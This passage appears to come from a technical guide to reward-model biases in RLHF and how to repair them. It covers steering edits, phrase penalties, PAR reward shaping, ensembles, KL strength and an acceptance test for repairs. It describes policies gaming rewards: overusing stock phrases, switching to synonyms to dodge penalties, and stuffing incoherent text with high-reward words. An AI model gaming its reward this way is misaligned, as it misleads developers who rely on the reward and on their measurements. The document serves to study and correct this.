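*One Bias After Another* applies this edit to five reward models. To find $p$, the researchers subtract the average representation of answers without a feature from the average representation of answers with it. The edit reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty in all five models, and biases about the position of an answer in a list in some of them. It did not work for the bias about agreement with the user, and the researchers also consider sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles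 too complex for this edit.

The uncertainty test comes closest to testing a stock phrase. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Here the reward models undervalue a phrase that can be useful. After the reward models were edited, the penalty shrank, and they still tended to prefer the direct version on questions they could answer.

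When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The edit could not reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. The edit will probably affect a fixed pleasantry as it did the uncertainty phrase, but it may work less well on "You're absolutely right" because users sometimes are right.

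The edits lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. The strength of the edit also matters. In a test of whether reward models score stated confidence higher only when an answer is correct, full removal raised one model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut another's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) changes the weights $w$ and leaves $h$ alone. Changing $w$ gives the same scores as changing $h$ if the direction and strength are the same. The method chooses the strength using held-out preference pairs, to limit the loss of accuracy. For each new dataset, it selects the attributes that most affect the scores and corrects those, without needing labels. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models on three tests of resistance to superficial features.

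| Test | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM's method | Fine-tuned on rewritten pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The results in the RRM column come from further fine-tuning existing reward models, whereas the original method trains new ones. RRM beat BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. Arena-StyleConflict sets style against people's choices, so an edit that simply penalized style would also score well on it. Even after BiasReducer, the reward models were right only about half the time on Arena-StyleConflict.

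The researchers also trained two small policies with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after the edit. For Qwen3-4B, Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one, and the score for unnecessary verbosity fell from 0.74 to 0.58. For Llama 3.2 3B, verbosity also fell and quality stayed the same. The attributes include length, confidence and emoji but no stock phrases, so a developer who wanted to target a phrase would have to add it as a new attribute and supply rewrites for it.

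CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, finds the reward model neurons whose activity correlates most with five features, including exclamation marks. It sets those neurons to their median values whenever the model scores an answer. This affects less than 2% of the neurons.

CIRM's effect depended on the reward model. GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, favoured the answer with more exclamation marks in 67.6% of the pairs where the counts differed, and CIRM lowered this to 61.9%. For FsfairX the rate rose slightly, from 52.0% to 53.0%, perhaps because the tuning procedure selected far fewer neurons. Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on GRM's labels, had a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% with CIRM and 37.5% without it.

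### Penalising the phrase

If the developer can't change the reward model, the training program can subtract a fixed penalty $c$ from the reward of every answer that contains the phrase. At the optimum, the phrase's odds change by a factor of $e^{(D-c)/\beta}$ instead of $e^{D/\beta}$. A penalty equal to the uplift $D$ brings the phrase back to its rate in the reference model, if nothing else about the answers differs.

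A small error in the penalty has a large effect when $\beta$ is small. With an uplift of 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a penalty of 1 reduces a phrase's frequency from 1% of answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000. That would do no harm if the phrase were a pleasantry, but it would nearly eliminate advice to call a doctor, even from answers that need it. Subtracting only the excess uplift keeps the part of the reward that readers' preferences justify.

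The policy can also switch to a synonym. Suppose "I hope this helps!" and "Hope that's useful!" each appear in 1% of answers before training and have uplifts of 0.50 and 0.45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal shares are 44% and 27%. A penalty of 0.50 on the first phrase cuts its share to 0.5%, but the second phrase's share rises to 48%. Nearly half of all answers still end with a pleasantry, but counting only the first phrase would make the repair look successful.

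The CIRM experiments may show such a switch between features. When the researchers added a length penalty to GRM's scores, a policy trained on the resulting labels wrote answers 22% shorter than one trained on the unpenalised scores, but used more exclamation marks (0.66 per answer instead of 0.50). Exclamation marks did not increase with FsfairX, and the figures come from one small benchmark, so chance may explain the difference. A developer who uses a penalty should apply it to the whole family of phrases and rerun the n-gram ranking after training.

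### Shaping the reward

Reward shaping transforms the score before the policy trains on it. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares the answer with one from the reference model:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's answer. It rises quickly at first and flattens as the answer's lead grows, so raising an already high score adds little. An uplift of 0.5 adds 0.12 to the shaped reward when the two answers start with equal scores, but only 0.018 when the policy's answer already leads by 3.

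The team trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and compared each policy with its starting model on AlpacaEval, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. After one pass through the data, the length-controlled win rate was 0.1% without reward shaping, 70.8% with PAR, and 67.0% with rewards rescaled by their running minimum and maximum. It was zero with rewards clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean.

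In a case study by Fu and colleagues, a policy trained without reward shaping was asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and produced phrases such as "VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". They describe the pattern as inserting superficially high-reward words into otherwise incoherent text. They did not measure how much these words raised the reward or count how often they appeared, so the example illustrates phrase gaming but does not establish which words raised the reward.

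Shaping is better at preventing this kind of collapse than at removing a pleasantry from sound answers. With the team's KL penalty weight of 0.005, even a gain of 0.018 in the shaped reward multiplies a phrase's odds by about 37 at the optimum.

PAR also helped less with GRPO. Without shaping, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its reward rose, and even with PAR it ended near 62%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works mainly by stabilising PPO's value function, which GRPO lacks. GRPO may also weaken PAR's effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify the small differences that PAR leaves.

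### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested combining them by the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the models' scores differ. Each reward model could add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would have made the median meaningless, so they first had to prevent this.

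Suppose five reward models score an answer equally, except that one adds 2.5 for a stock phrase. The mean rises by 0.5, the median stays the same, and the mean minus the standard deviation falls by 0.5. If all five models add 0.5 for the phrase, all three measures rise by 0.5, so the ensemble offers no protection.

In the experiments, ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single reward models, and they worked best when their members came from separate pretraining runs. But assistants tuned for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, because all the members made the same error. An ensemble could fail to prevent overuse of a stock phrase for the same reason.

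Five separate pretraining runs take a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared network or averaging the weights of several reward models. Weight averaging reached a win rate of 60.7% in the PAR comparison, but this fell in a second pass through the data.

### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

Raising $\beta$ makes a rewarded phrase rarer at the optimum, but it also limits improvements. If 1% of the reference model's answers contain a better explanation that earns one extra point of reward, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the optimal share of such answers from over 99% to 7%. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the KL penalty does not directly address the reward model's errors. Raising $\beta$ can still help when a policy has already over-optimized the reward. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, raising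 the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and improved the win rate.

Stopping training earlier also limits the spread, and requires no extra training if the developer has saved checkpoints. Win rates on fresh prompts are the best guide to when to stop, and InfoRM's share of outliers can serve as an additional warning sign. With PAR, the win rate was still high when the training reward levelled off, so Fu and colleagues suggest stopping at that point. A phrase may already be common by then, as "bye" was in the Meta version that its developers judged acceptable.

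### Repairing the trained policy

Fixing the reward doesn't remove a habit that the policy has already learned. With a KL penalty, if the phrase's uplift is now zero, the optimal policy uses the phrase exactly as often as the reference model does. A developer who continues training from the gamed policy and also makes it the new reference model therefore preserves the habit. If that model uses the phrase in 60% of its answers, the optimal policy does too. Training without a KL penalty doesn't push the policy to drop the phrase either.

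The more reliable fix is to retrain with the repaired reward from a checkpoint saved before the phrase spread. Before retraining, the developer should count the phrase in that checkpoint's answers, because the checkpoint's training data may include outputs from an earlier model that already overused the phrase.

For the same reason, developers need to filter a policy's answers before reusing them as examples. They should remove only enough examples to make the phrase about as common as it is in a clean model's answers, because removing every occurrence would teach the next model to avoid the phrase even where it belongs. The filter should also cover paraphrases, much as OpenAI searched for other creature words besides "goblins".

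Instructing the model not to use the phrase, as OpenAI did with Codex, works immediately and requires no training. But it leaves the cause in place, so the habit can return when someone uses the model without the instruction, and training the next model on those answers can pass the habit on. Anyone measuring the habit should therefore leave the instruction out.

### The acceptance test

A repair has to pass four checks, all on prompts and answers that played no part in making it.

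The excess uplift should be close to zero, and $\beta$ determines how close. The remaining uplift must be below $\beta \ln 2$ to keep the phrase's odds from more than doubling at the optimum. This limit is 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If uplifts vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1, measuring the mean uplift to within 0.07 takes about 800 pairs. When $\beta$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.007 and the test takes about 80,000 pairs. A clearly negative excess uplift is also a failure, because the repaired reward would then suppress the phrase more than readers want. The excess uplift should also be close to zero on each topic separately.

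Paraphrases must pass the same test, so the tester measures the uplift of each phrase in the family. The tester then searches the repaired reward model again for phrases that it newly overvalues. If the developer fixed the problem with a penalty, the test has to include the penalty, because the policy trains on the reward and penalty combined.

The repaired reward model must also remain accurate on ordinary preference pairs. Both versions should judge the same pairs so that the tester can count the changed verdicts. If 60 of 2,000 verdicts become wrong and 40 become right, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Accuracy can fall in one area even when the average is good, as RRM's loss on reasoning shows. The accepted loss should also be small. *One Bias After Another* accepts any loss clearly under 5 points, but that is roughly the gap between the first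 and fifth reward models on that benchmark. Where the original labels favoured the phrase, the repair is meant to reduce agreement with them, so the tester should report pairs without the phrase separately.

As a last check, the developer trains two policies from the same clean checkpoint, one on the old reward and one on the repaired reward, with the same prompts and settings. Judges then compare the policies' answers blind, and the policy trained on the repaired reward should win more often. Each reward needs several runs because different runs can settle on different phrases. The improvement may appear only when judges compare sets of ten answers from each policy, rather than single answers.

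The tester also counts phrases in the new policy's answers. If the old phrase spreads again despite an uplift near zero, it may be appearing in answers that score well for other reasons, or it may raise the reward on a kind of prompt that the tests left out. Comparing rewards for answers to the same prompt with and without the phrase, topic by topic, can show which topics to investigate.
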